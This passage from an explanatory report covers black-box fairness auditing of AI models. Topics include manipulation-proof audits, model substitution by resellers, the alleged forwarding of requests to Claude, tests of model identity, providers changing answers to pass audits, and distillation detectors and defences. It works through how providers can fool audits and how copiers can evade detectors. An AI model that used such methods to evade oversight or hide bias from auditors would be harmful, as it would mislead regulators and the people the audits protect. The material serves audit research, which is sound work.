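Yan and Zhang also built a practical version of their strategy and tested it on logistic regression, a type of linear classifier, with data on criminal defendants and on students. When allowed 20 to 120 queries, this version always left a narrower range of possible gaps than random sampling or a standard method for learning the model. It was not consistently the most accurate at estimating the current model's gap, which is a different goal.

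### Why flexible models defeat the guarantee

The pass-mark audit works because each answer rules out many models. If the model accepts the 8th-highest applicant, it must also accept the seven above. A more flexible model need not follow any such pattern, as Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues showed in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024). They considered a company whose models can give any combination of answers, so that one answer reveals nothing about the next. The range of gaps that remains possible after an audit is then

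range = (share of group 1 not queried) + (share of group 2 not queried)

The range starts at 2, because the gap can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. An auditor who queries 10% of each group reduces it only to 1.8. A manipulation-proof estimate with an error of 5 points needs a range of 0.1, so the auditor would have to query 95% of each group. The formula contains only the number of applicants queried from each group, so choosing them strategically works no better than choosing them at random. The same holds if the auditor doesn't know what kind of model the company uses, since any pattern of answers is then possible.

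For such a model, a manipulation-proof audit requires learning the model, at least for that pool of applicants. An auditor who has asked the model about 95% of them knows nearly all its decisions on the pool.

Godinot and colleagues then tested less extreme cases. They trained linear models, small neural networks called perceptrons, decision trees and boosted trees (sums of many small trees) on three data sets, using 500 combinations of settings, and audited a random 10% of each data set. The models that could best fit random labels were the hardest to audit. On two data sets, some of these models left a range of almost 2. The most accurate models were usually easy to audit, which helps the auditor if the company is honest. But a company that wanted to evade audits could choose the settings that made auditing hardest and, in most cases, lose less than one percentage point of accuracy.

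The researchers conclude that regulators need more than black-box access, or should require companies to supply certificates of fairness that are easy to check. They also extend their claim, with weaker support, to the large models now in commercial use, which can memorise arbitrary training labels and still predict well. In the most natural case, where the auditor samples the same proportion of both groups, their lower bound for such models is zero or negative, so it rules out nothing.

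Even when models are flexible, random sampling remains just as accurate for the model that answers the queries. A regulator worried about later changes can repeat the audit with newly drawn applicants after each update, using another 1,540 queries each time for the 5-point margin. The company cannot prepare answers for applicants it has not yet seen. A repeat audit assumes that the provider gives the auditor the same model as everyone else, which it may not do.

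The framework also assumes that a model always gives the same answer to the same query, but a hosted language model can change its answer between runs even at temperature zero. An auditor who repeats an old query and gets a new answer therefore cannot tell from that alone whether the company has switched models.

### Asking only for comparisons

An auditor might expose less of the model by requesting less information about its decisions. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, September 2026), the auditor submits one applicant from each group, and the company returns only the difference between the two decisions: +1 if only the first applicant gets a yes, −1 if only the second does, and 0 if the decisions are the same. The average of these differences equals the parity gap however the auditor pairs the applicants, because pairs with the same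 answer contribute 0 whether that answer was yes or no.

The protection is only partial. A difference of 0 hides both decisions, but a difference of +1 or −1 reveals both. In the earlier example of eight résumés, Model A's answer depended on the name for four of them, so comparison queries would disclose 8 of its 16 decisions, but only 2 of Model B's. Comparison queries therefore disclose more about a model whose answers differ within more pairs. The company, or an intermediary it trusts, also has to calculate the differences, because an outsider using an ordinary API sees each answer separately.

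Ajarra and Basu measure exposure as identity leakage, the number of bits by which an audit reduces uncertainty about which model the company uses:

leakage = log₂(number of possible models before / number still possible after)

An audit that narrows 1,000 possible models to 20 leaks about 5.6 bits. In the pass-mark example, the auditor who narrowed 17 possibilities to two learned 3.1 of the 4.1 bits needed to identify the model, while the auditor who sent no queries learned none.

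Their theory shows that comparisons can be much easier to learn than the model itself. They construct a case with linear classifiers in which learning the comparisons takes only a few queries, while the number needed to learn the model has no useful limit. But this advantage depends on restricting which pairs the auditor may submit. The model always gives opposite decisions to applicants with exactly opposite features, so comparing two such applicants would reveal both decisions and remove the advantage.

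The paper also proves that it is computationally hard to find a small set of comparison queries that would identify any model on a given list. This offers less security than it seems to, because a copier does not need the smallest possible set of queries or an exact identification, and the problem is just as hard with ordinary yes-or-no answers. The paper's experiments are stronger evidence for confidentiality. Comparison audits leaked much less about the model than audits that reconstructed it, in tests on data about defendants, borrowers and students with linear models, random forests (collections of decision trees) and small neural networks. They usually estimated the gap more accurately too, though the reconstruction estimate was essentially perfect when it found the exact model.

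Ajarra and Basu describe a fundamental trade-off between confidentiality and reliable auditing, which follows from several of their results taken together. They prove that an auditor cannot learn the comparisons reliably without a minimum number of queries, which grows with the complexity of the comparisons. Each informative answer also rules out some models. A dishonest company makes the trade-off worse. If it corrupts some answers to hide bias, the auditor has to replace each query with several similar ones and accept the most common answer. The number of repeats is

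R = 2 / (1 − 2β)² × ln(2N/δ)

where N is the number of queries an honest company would require, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and β is the chance that a single answer is wrong, either because the company changed it or because the similar pair really differs. With N at 100 and δ at 0.05, the auditor needs 26 repeats if β is 0.1 and 415 if it is 0.4. As β approaches one half, the number grows without limit.

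Repetition worked well in their test. When a company tried to corrupt 40% of answers about a linear model of criminal defendants, the comparison audit's average error rose only from 0.019 to 0.021. The reconstruction audit's error rose from zero to 0.074, and the company hid its bias in one of five runs. The test assumed that similar applicants usually get the same decision, which may not be true of a language model that reacts to small changes in wording.

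### Building a surrogate on purpose

Some auditors deliberately copy the model by training a surrogate, which they use to investigate bias. In distill-and-compare, which Sarah Tan and colleagues introduced in 2018, the auditor trains a transparent model to imitate a black box's risk scores and a second transparent model to predict actual outcomes, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan. If the first model penalises some characteristic much more than the second does, the black box may be giving it more weight than the outcomes justify. The method needs only existing scores and outcomes, so the auditor need not query the black box. Tan and colleagues applied it to scoring systems used in criminal justice and lending, not to language models.

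*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, January 2026) is the first study described in this section to test a language model. Its method, BAFA (Bounded Active Fairness Auditor), adapts the idea of tracking every model consistent with the answers seen.

BAFA first queries the audited model on a small set of texts and records its scores. It then trains two surrogates based on BERT, a small language model from 2018. Both must match the recorded scores within a set tolerance, but one is trained to have as much bias as possible and the other as little as possible. The gap between their bias values shows how much uncertainty remains, and the midpoint is the estimate. BAFA then queries the audited model on the texts where the surrogates disagree most and retrains them, repeating this until the gap is narrow enough or the query budget runs out.

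It measures bias as the difference in a model's AUC between two groups, not as the parity gap. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive example, such as a toxic comment, above a randomly chosen negative one. If the AUC is 0.90 for comments about one group and 0.76 for comments about another, the difference is 0.14.

That was roughly the gap in the first model audited, a version of the language model HateBERT that the researchers had deliberately trained on biased labels. The second was OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which read short biographies, named each person's occupation and gave a confidence score. Its gap between men and women was only about 0.02 to 0.045. The table shows how many queries each method needed before its average error over 20 runs fell below a target. Stratified sampling draws texts at random within each group.

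| Model | Target error | Stratified sampling | Surrogates with stratified sampling | BAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT with planted bias | 0.02 | 5,956 | 457 | 144 |
| HateBERT with planted bias | 0.05 | 452 | 137 | 80 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 1,748 | 512 | 340 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 212 | 210 | 148 |

At the stricter target, BAFA needed about 41 times fewer queries than stratified sampling for HateBERT and five times fewer for GPT-4.1-mini. Most of the reduction came from using surrogates, and the rest came from choosing the queries. The 41-fold figure comes from a favourable case, with a large planted bias and a model closely related to BERT. The results for GPT-4.1-mini are a better guide to auditing a commercial model, but the looser target means little there. The true gap was below 0.05, so an auditor who reported zero without sending any queries would also have met that target.

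BAFA's range is not a manipulation-proof guarantee either, because it covers only models that BERT can imitate. GPT-4.1-mini is much larger than BERT and built differently. The true gap lay inside the range more than 95% of the time for HateBERT, but less often for GPT-4.1-mini. Hartmann and colleagues advise treating the range as a practical indicator when the surrogate and the audited model differ this much. BAFA was also less accurate than simple sampling during the first 100 to 120 queries to GPT-4.1-mini.

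Fewer queries do not necessarily make an audit cheaper. At 4.8 cents per query, the price in the earlier résumé example, reducing 1,748 queries to 340 would save about $68, but BAFA has to retrain its surrogates on graphics processors after every round. The researchers acknowledge that this conflicts with their aim of helping auditors with few resources. The method makes more sense when a provider limits the number of queries or when an auditor has to check many groups repeatedly.

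BAFA also provides the best evidence so far that an auditor can measure a language model's bias before having a good copy of the model. Hartmann and colleagues report that a surrogate imitated the audited model reliably only after roughly 500 to 750 queries, while BAFA reached its stricter target after 144 and 340. BAFA could do this because it uses surrogates only to choose which texts to ask about, so they don't have to reproduce the scores accurately. Even an accurate surrogate would copy only how GPT-4.1-mini matches biographies to occupations, a very small part of what the model can do.

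## Which model answered, and whether it answered the auditor as it answers others

An estimate of a model's bias describes whatever system answered the auditor's queries. When an auditor requests GPT-4.1-mini through an API, nothing in the reply proves that GPT-4.1-mini wrote it, or that the provider treated the request like everyone else's.

### What a product name leaves open

Model substitution means serving a different model, or an altered version, under the name the customer asked for. Providers have a financial motive, because they can charge for an expensive model while running a cheaper one. They can also save money through quantisation, which reduces memory and computing needs by storing each weight with fewer bits. But a name can stop identifying one fixed system without any deception. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that routine operations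 can cause this even when the provider considers the model unchanged.

Each kind of change can create a bias finding or hide one:

| Change | How it can create a finding | How it can hide one |
|---|---|---|
| Silent update | It comes between the two groups' prompts and shifts everyone's acceptance rate | The shift happens to offset a real gap |
| Quantised version | Small changes in the logits push one group's borderline applicants below the cut-off | The same changes push them above it |
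| New system prompt | A description of the employer brings out a gap | An instruction not to discriminate suppresses a gap |
| Routing between models | Some answers come from a more biased model | Models with opposite biases cancel out |
| Reseller | The reseller's cheaper model has a bias that the named model lacks | The cheaper model ignores names |

Suppose an auditor sends all the résumés with white names on Monday and all those with Black names on Tuesday. Overnight, the provider replaces a model that accepts 50% of applicants with one that accepts 46%. The audit shows a four-point gap in favour of white names, although neither version treats the names differently. Sending the résumés in random order, as Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend, prevents this error, but the result is then an average over two models.

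Routing has a similar effect. If a share π of requests goes to a substitute, whatever the name on the résumé, the expected result is

measured gap = (1 − π) × gap of the named model + π × gap of the substitute

If the named model favours white names by 6 points, the substitute favours Black names by 4, and 60% of requests go to the substitute, the measured gap is zero.

Researchers who buy access from resellers may get answers from a different model than the one they requested. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to models in regions where the developers don't offer it, without documenting where the answers come from. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers. Peer-reviewed venues had accepted 116 of those papers. They tested three of the services closely. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered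 83.82% of a set of medical questions correctly through the official API, but only about 37% through each of the three services.

The researchers also compared the replies with the "fingerprints" of known models, their characteristic responses to certain prompts. Of 24 endpoints (the addresses at which an API serves particular models), 11 failed this check and another three deviated substantially. Zhang and colleagues caution that a failed check is evidence that another model was substituted but does not prove it, and that the three services they tested may not represent the other 14.

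They did not measure bias, but their safety results show errors in both directions. On harmfulness, some resellers' models scored well below the official model, and others scored nearly twice as high. A paper that relied on one of these services could have missed a real problem or reported one that the named model doesn't have.

### Claude's answers under other names

Even an auditor who buys access directly from a model's developer may receive another model's answers. In September 2026 Anthropic alleged that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and DeepSeek had silently forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. Anthropic says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

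According to Anthropic, DeepSeek searched incoming requests for text that identified coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode, tagged the users, and relayed requests from some of them to Claude Opus. Xiaomi also sent its customers' conversations to Claude, but Anthropic found no sign that Xiaomi gave customers Claude's answers.

Some of the customers had strong reasons to avoid an American provider. One, whom Anthropic believes was affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance records on one person and asked what they thought was Kimi whether that person was behaving abnormally. An IT operator working with data from a Russian defence agency exposed live database credentials in requests to DeepSeek. It is very unlikely that either knew where the data was going.

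Anthropic could see the requests, but not what Moonshot's or DeepSeek's customers saw. It may have recognised Claude's earlier answers in follow-up messages, since software normally resends the whole conversation with each message, but it does not explain how it knows what customers saw. Neither company responded to questions about the US agencies' September advisory. The Chinese government rejected the distillation accusations in July, before this allegation.

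If the allegation is true, an audit of Kimi or DeepSeek through the developer's API may partly describe Claude. An auditor looking for Chinese state influence, for example, could receive some of Claude's answers about Chinese politics and conclude that Kimi is more candid than it is. Nobody outside the companies can correct for this, because Anthropic doesn't report what share of either company's traffic went to Claude.

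The risk also depends on how the auditor sends the prompts. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek selected users of coding tools, so a plain script that submits résumés would be less likely to trigger forwarding than an audit run through Claude Code. Anthropic describes no comparable rule for Moonshot. Where a developer has published a model's weights, the safest approach is to also test a downloaded copy, which cannot forward anything to Claude, and report those results separately.

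### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

An auditor can also test statistically whether an API serves the model it advertises. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, start from the null hypothesis that, for a chosen set of prompts, the API gives every possible answer with the same probability as a trusted reference. The auditor collects answers from both and counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token or character. The distance between the API and the reference is

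D = (average matches within the reference's answers) + (average matches within the API's answers) − 2 × (average matches between the two sets)

Suppose the answers are 50 tokens long. The reference's answers match one another at 20 positions on average, the API's match one another at 22, and answers from different sets match at 15. D is then 20 + 22 − 2 × 15 = 12. If both sets came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal and D would be close to zero. To test whether chance could produce a distance of 12, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates D each time.

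The basic version sends the API 25 prompts, ten times each, and collects 250 short answers. In simulations, it detected quantised and watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written.) It was much worse at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, the mildest form of compression tested. It nearly always detected a completely different model, but missed about a quarter of swaps between some closely related Llama models.

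In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven endpoints gave answers detectably different from those of Meta's published weights. The answers from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this connection and states that no provider saw the results before publication. The researchers released their code so that others can check the results.

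A detectable difference may not be deceptive or harmful. The test also doesn't require public weights, because an auditor can use the same API's answers from last month as the reference. This shows whether a closed model has changed, but not whether last month's model was the right one.

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send 100 ordinary user prompts to the API once each, because a provider could notice repeated prompts. They also run each prompt 100 times on their own copy of the model. They score every answer by how unusual its words are according to that copy, then rank the API's answer among the copy's 100 answers to the same prompt.

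The null hypothesis is again that both sources give every answer with the same probability. If so, the API's answers should be spread evenly over the ranks, with about ten of the 100 in the most unusual tenth. If 30 fall there, the API is probably serving something else.

Zhu and colleagues also simulated providers that substituted a model for only some requests. Averaged over all shares of substituted requests, from none to all, the test detected a hidden system prompt meant to disable safeguards 86% to 90% of the time. It detected versions quantised to 4 bits per weight 39% to 64% of the time and 8-bit versions only 5% to 13% of the time, compared with a false-alarm rate of about 5% for a test with the usual threshold. The test also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples. But the auditor must be able to run a copy of the model, so the test cannot check GPT-6 Astra or Claude. The researchers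 did not try it against a provider that knows the method.

Software differences can also trigger these tests, even when a provider is serving the model it claims to serve. Zhu and colleagues found that the two-sample test always flagged one Mistral endpoint, which turned out to omit a space at the start of each answer. Once they restored the space, the detection rate fell to 21%. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports large distances between copies of the same model even at a reputable provider. There, the two-sample test detected quantised versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. The paper also tested attacks that randomly substitute another model for part of the traffic.

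Newer methods address some of these weaknesses. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests models on facts so obscure that a model only just knows them, or always gets them wrong in the same way. For example, a model might always give the same wrong opening year for a minor bridge, a mistake another model would be unlikely to repeat. The test works on closed models because it compares a reseller with the developer's official API.

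The auditor first measures how often the official model disagrees with its own earlier answers. If it disagrees on 16 of 200 questions, the researchers' rule allows for a true rate of up to about 14%. A reseller whose answers differ on 60 of the 200, or 30%, would be far above that.

Fang and colleagues detected all 155 substitutions they tested among 16 commercial endpoints, and had no false alarms in 46 trials that compared a model with itself. In simulations, they detected substitution 95% of the time even when only 15% of requests went to another model. They flagged 7 of 28 real endpoints on six platforms, mostly for expensive closed models. But 46 trials are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of around 6%, so one or two of the seven could be mistakes.

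| | Two-sample test | Rank-based test | KBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Weights the auditor can run, or the API's own earlier answers | Weights the auditor can run | The developer's official API |
| Cost of one test | 250 API answers, under $1 | 100 API answers and 10,000 local ones | About $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra, once the reference exists |
| Main weakness | Mild compression, mixed traffic, formatting differences | 8-bit compression | A reseller that recognises the questions |

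Two other methods from 2026 address the same problems. *API-TAIL* (2026) separates legitimate changes in settings, which shift all the answers, from partial substitution, which adds a few answers that the named model would rarely give. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) tries to verify a model from one-token answers to trivial prompts, so that continuous checks on many endpoints cost only cents.

A bias auditor should mix these checks with the audit prompts and send both from the same account. A check made a week earlier on another account is weak evidence about which model graded the résumés.

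### How few answers a provider has to change

Even if the right model is running, the provider may change its answers for the auditor. Regulators often have to announce an audit in advance, and a provider can sometimes recognise the auditor's queries. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. Meta tracked the keywords that Japanese regulators used to look for scams, ran the same searches itself, and deleted the advertisements the regulators would have found.

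Hiding a bias in this way can take very few changes. Suppose a model passes an audit if the acceptance rates of two groups differ by no more than a threshold ε. To turn a fail into a pass, the provider must change at least

(true gap − ε) × size of the smaller group

answers, rounded up. Each change moves one group's acceptance rate by one divided by the size of that group, so changes in the smaller group have the most effect.

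Suppose an audit covers 400 applications, 200 from each group, and a model passes if the groups' acceptance rates differ by at most 5 percentage points. The model accepts 64 applicants from the first group (32%) and 52 from the second (26%), so it fails with a gap of 6 points. To pass, the provider needs to change (0.06 − 0.05) × 200 = 2 answers. If it tells the auditor that the model accepted two more applicants from the second group, that group's rate rises to 27% and the model passes. The provider has altered 0.5% of the answers and need not change how it treats real applicants.

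An auditor can try to catch this with queries whose true answers are already known, perhaps because someone sent them earlier through an ordinary account. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues call these canaries. If a provider changes m of n answers and the auditor has k canaries, the chance of catching at least one change is

1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

where q is the chance that the provider does not recognise a canary. With q at 0.8 and two changes among 400 answers, 50 canaries would expose the provider only 18% of the time.

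Random changes in a language model's answers weaken this check. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured a 2.3% rate of such changes for one hosted model at temperature zero. At that rate, an honest provider would give a different answer to at least one of 50 canaries about 69% of the time. The auditor would therefore have to look for more changes than that rate predicts.

### Three remedies and what they assume

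Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues propose hiding from the provider which answers the auditor will use. The provider first answers a larger set of queries, say 2,000 applications, and commits to the answers so that it cannot change them later. The auditor then picks 400 at random and fetches only those, using private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that keeps a database's owner from learning which entries someone has read.

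In the example, the provider could reduce the gap across all 2,000 applications from 6 points to 5 by changing 10 answers, or 0.5%. But the gap among the auditor's 400 applications will differ from the overall gap by chance, so the provider would still fail about half the time. To fail less often, it could remove the whole gap by changing 60 answers, or 3%, but 50 canaries would then expose it about 70% of the time. The model would still fail about one time in five because the applications are chosen at random. A perfectly fair model would fail as often, so 400 applications are too few for a 5-point threshold.

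The researchers' tests used data on borrowers, defendants and online posts. With 50 canaries, hiding the audit set raised the chance of detection from 20% to 36% for gender in the credit data, and from 68% to 90% for race in the data on defendants. For the posts it rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%, partly because one group was small. These figures compare a provider that removes half the gap from a known audit set with one that removes all of it from the larger set. A provider willing to risk failing the audit could change fewer answers. The researchers' theorem does not rule this out, because it gives a number of changes that is enough to pass reliably, not the smallest number that might work.

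*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proposes auditing a model with data for which the auditor already knows the correct answers. If a provider changes answers to look fair, some of the changes will be wrong, and its model may look less accurate than an honest model should. The auditor has to keep the data private. The paper proves that a provider that knows which models the auditor would accept as honest can always choose answers that look both fair and honest.

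This remedy can miss a lot. In experiments with census records and photographs of celebrities, a provider could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. Using more data, up to 5,000 examples, reduced the gap a provider could hide to zero for only one of the four combinations of model and task shown, which involved recognising whether a person was smiling. Good models rarely make mistakes on that easy task, so altered answers are noticeable. Honest models in the study were wrong on roughly 10% to 20% of examples, and two altered answers in 400 would go unnoticed among that many errors. In hiring, there may be no agreed correct answer to compare with.

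Pooling results from many organisations makes an audit look like ordinary use. In Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), organisations such as hospitals or employers each send their own queries to a language model. They share only the number of queries about each group and how many of those received a yes. Adding up these counts gives the same parity gap that a single auditor with all the queries would find, even if each organisation sees a very different population.

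The weakness is that participants can lie. In a test with 20 honest organisations, two others working for the provider invented counts that made a 23-point gap look smaller than 5 points. Biswas and colleagues collect counts over many rounds and give less weight to participants whose new counts don't fit their earlier ones. This reduced the share of audits that an unfair model passed from 97% to 3% in tests with 1 to 19 dishonest participants. The attackers in those tests adjusted their false counts every round, which is what the defence is designed to detect. A participant that reported the same false rates from the start would be much harder to detect.

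| | Hidden audit set | Private labelled data | Pooled queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the provider cooperate? | Yes | No, beyond answering queries | No, beyond answering queries |
| What the provider must not know | Which answers the auditor fetched | The auditor's labelled data | Which requests belong to the audit |
| What the auditor needs | A large, representative set of queries and some known answers | Correct answers to a task that honest models do well | Many participants with realistic queries, most of them honest |

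The first remedy suits a regulator that can order a provider to take part. A researcher with only an ordinary API account can use the other two. Pooling fits language models best because it doesn't require a correct answer to every prompt. It also suits paired prompts, which a provider can easily recognise when both versions come from one account, because two participants can each send one version.

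## Telling an auditor from a copier

Auditors sometimes spread paired prompts over several accounts to keep the provider from recognising the audit. This makes the auditors look like copiers, because groups of accounts sending similar prompts are one of the main signs of distillation that Anthropic watches for. A provider that wants to stop copying without obstructing audits has to tell auditors from copiers using what it can see.

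### What the provider can compare

A single query rarely shows whether the sender is an auditor or a copier, since either might ask a model to grade a résumé. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an association of AI developers, describes copiers who ask a model to criticise reasoning or grade another model's answers. It also notes that researchers increasingly automate evaluations by having models grade other models.

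Over many queries, a provider can compare five things, and each can mislead it:

| | Typical copier | Typical auditor | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Thousands to millions of queries | Hundreds to tens of thousands | Salinas and colleagues collected 168,000 replies |
| Variety | Many different prompts about a valuable skill | A few prompts with small changes | Gao and colleagues used thousands of real job postings |
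| Accounts | Many, often under false names | One or a few | Pooled audits use many accounts |
| Identity | A competitor or a reseller | A university, regulator or audit firm | Competitors also publish audits |
| Later use | Trains a model | Publishes an estimate | Some auditors train surrogates |

The number of requests is a poor way to tell a large automated audit from copying. Salinas and colleagues collected more replies for their audit than the roughly 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February 2026. The variety of prompts is a better clue in this case, because the audit used only 1,680 different prompts, sent 100 times each, and would make a poor training set. Variety is less helpful for the race test by Gao and colleagues, who sent each of fourteen models about 48,000 different applicant profiles. Reply length is a better clue there, since a student model learns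 very little from a one-word yes or no. Length doesn't help when an auditor studies essays or explanations.

An audit is harder to tell from copying when a competitor runs it. To test for political bias, Anthropic sent 1,350 pairs of requests to the models of four competitors, and a few thousand well-chosen answers can be enough to train a useful student model. Those companies could not have told from the traffic whether Anthropic intended to grade the replies or train on them.

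The hardest case to classify is a university team that trains a surrogate and releases it, because the team is copying for an auditor's purpose. A surrogate as narrow as those of Hartmann and colleagues does the provider no obvious commercial harm. But if a team trained a surrogate on reasoning from many subjects and published the weights, a competitor could use it whatever the team had intended. The range of the surrogate's skills and the terms of its release therefore matter more than who trained it. Publishing an audit's full transcripts creates a similar problem, because it lets other researchers check the result but also gives copiers free training data.

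A university email address doesn't show whether someone is an auditor or a copier. According to Anthropic, people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its routes for educational users, security researchers and startups. In response, the company made its identity checks stricter for all three groups, which also means more checks for honest researchers.

### Detectors that look at traffic

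Traffic detectors judge many queries together. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, turn each query into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that software can measure how similar two queries are. They then compare a batch of 1,500 new queries with past traffic from ordinary users:

distance = (average similarity within past traffic) + (average similarity within the new batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

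The detector has the same form as the test for whether two endpoints serve the same model. It raises an alarm if the distance is greater than 95% of the distances between pairs of ordinary batches, and it needs no examples of copying.

In tests with fourteen combinations of copying and ordinary queries, the detector flagged every batch made up entirely of copying queries and 0.3% of ordinary batches. It flagged 93.7% of batches when 10% of the queries came from a copier, and 59% when 5% did. PRADA, an older detector, flagged 77.8% of the pure copying batches and 7.3% of the ordinary ones.

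The false-alarm rate of 0.3% applies to users who resemble past users, because the researchers took the ordinary test queries from the same sources as the reference traffic, and auditors may not resemble past users. Suppose the average similarity is 0.2 within ordinary traffic and 0.15 between ordinary traffic and résumé-grading prompts. A copier who changes the résumé, job and rubric every time might have an average similarity of 0.5 within a batch, which gives a distance of 0.2 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.4. An auditor who changes only the name might have a similarity of 0.95 and therefore a distance of 0.85, so the detector would score the auditor as more suspicious than the copier.

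Liu and colleagues tested ten defences in their October 2026 benchmark, which follows copying from the first query to the finished student model. They ran the same kind of detector on smaller batches of 50 queries. It caught every batch from a copying method that generates its questions from templates and follow-ups, but none from a method that takes its questions from a fixed pool, 80% of which came from real chatbot users. The detector raised no false alarms, but the researchers checked only four ordinary batches, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 50%.

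These detectors measure how unusual the queries are, so they can miss a copier who asks ordinary questions and flag an auditor who asks unusual ones.

### Why most flagged accounts may be innocent

Even an accurate detector flags many innocent accounts if copying is rare. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a copier, and a detector catches 95% of copiers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 accounts:

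| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Copiers | 100 | 95 |
| Everyone else | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,094 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged accounts, about 9%, belong to copiers. If one account in 100 belonged to a copier, that share would be 49%. For copiers to make up 90% of flagged accounts with the original proportion of copiers, the detector could flag only about one innocent account in 9,500.

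A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. Suppose the provider retests the 1,094 flagged accounts with an independent test that has the same error rates. About 90 copiers and 10 innocent users would remain, so copiers would make up 90% of the accounts flagged twice. Payment records and network addresses can provide evidence that is fairly independent of what the prompts contain, and Anthropic combined such clues when it attributed the copying campaigns it found.

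Auditors benefit less from a second check than other innocent users do. An auditor whose repetitive prompts trigger the first test will probably trigger any other test that looks for repetition. The false-alarm rate can therefore be high for auditors even when the average is very low, because auditors are too few to affect the average noticeably.

### Answers that are harder to learn from

Providers can also change what they send back. In DistillGuard, Jiang tested nine ways of altering or shortening a teacher model's answers, and measured how much each one harmed results for ordinary users as well as for the student. The table shows some of the scores on competition mathematics. The middle three teacher scores are calculated from the losses Jiang reports.

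| Defence | Student's score | Teacher's score for ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 78.4% |
| Heaviest paraphrasing | 69.4% | 72% |
| Deliberately wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 60% |
| Replies limited to 512 tokens | 64.4% | 68% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 12.6% |

Paraphrasing, wrong answers and shorter replies all harm ordinary users more than they harm the copier, although wrong answers did lower the student's conversation score from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10. Removing the reasoning was the only defence that greatly reduced the student's mathematical ability.

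Removing the reasoning lowered the teacher's score to 12.6%, which is puzzling because deleting the steps from a finished reply should leave the final answer unchanged. The deletion may have damaged many of the answers too. If so, the student learned partly from damaged answers, and the missing reasoning explains only some of its decline. Jiang also tested only one teacher and one student, both made by Alibaba, and did not test a copier who tries to filter the answers.

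Liu and colleagues tested three newer defences designed to make answers poor training data. Two change the teacher's choice of words as it writes, and the third rewrites the finished answer. Across nine combinations of defence and copying method, changes in the student's average accuracy ranged from −3.5 to +0.6 percentage points, with increases in two. Most changes were under one point and could easily be chance.

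*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) changes how the provider chooses the random numbers that select each token, without changing the model's probabilities. The provider sorts prompts into groups by meaning and counts how many prompts from each group an account has sent. The group and the count determine the random numbers. A single account gets new random numbers each time, so its answers are as varied as before. But the fifth prompt in a group from one account uses the same random numbers as the fifth prompt in that group from any other account.

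A copier with many accounts therefore collects many near-duplicates. In the simplest case, 100 accounts that each send the same prompt 1,000 times would receive 100,000 replies but only 1,000 different random draws. Statistical error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of independent examples, so the copier's error could be ten times larger than with 100,000 independent replies.

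The defence had a moderate effect in tests. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 43.6% on school mathematics problems before training, 73.4% after training on ordinary answers and 62.7% after training on linked answers. The test favoured the defence because each original prompt appeared in ten different wordings.

This defence could badly mislead a pooled audit. Suppose 20 organisations send the same 100 prompts in the same order. They would count 2,000 replies but might have only 100 independent ones, in which case they would underestimate their standard error by a factor of about 4.5. An auditor who measured the noise floor by repeating prompts from different accounts could also conclude that the model never changes its answer. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that the defence could make large academic evaluations less reliable, and recommend that providers offer approved access without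 linked randomness for such work.

*Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) describes a system that tries to waste the copier's queries. It gives each query a suspicion score. Once the score passes a threshold, the system adds a sentence to each reply mentioning an obscure concept of little use to a student model, such as an obsolete medical theory. A copier who follows up on these mentions uses more and more queries on useless facts. In tests on medicine, finance and law, this reduced the student's agreement with the original model by 6.2% on average, without reducing accuracy for the ordinary users in the study.

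Those ordinary users asked questions from standard tests, and an auditor might fare worse. The suspicion score rises with long queries, words such as "explain" and sustained use. The earlier résumé prompt is long and asks for an explanation. With the paper's settings and an assumed budget of 1,000 queries, the system would take about 143 queries to flag an auditor using that prompt. The grades might not change, but the added sentences would affect any measure of the explanations' length, tone or relevance.

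### Marks, family resemblance and hidden reasoning

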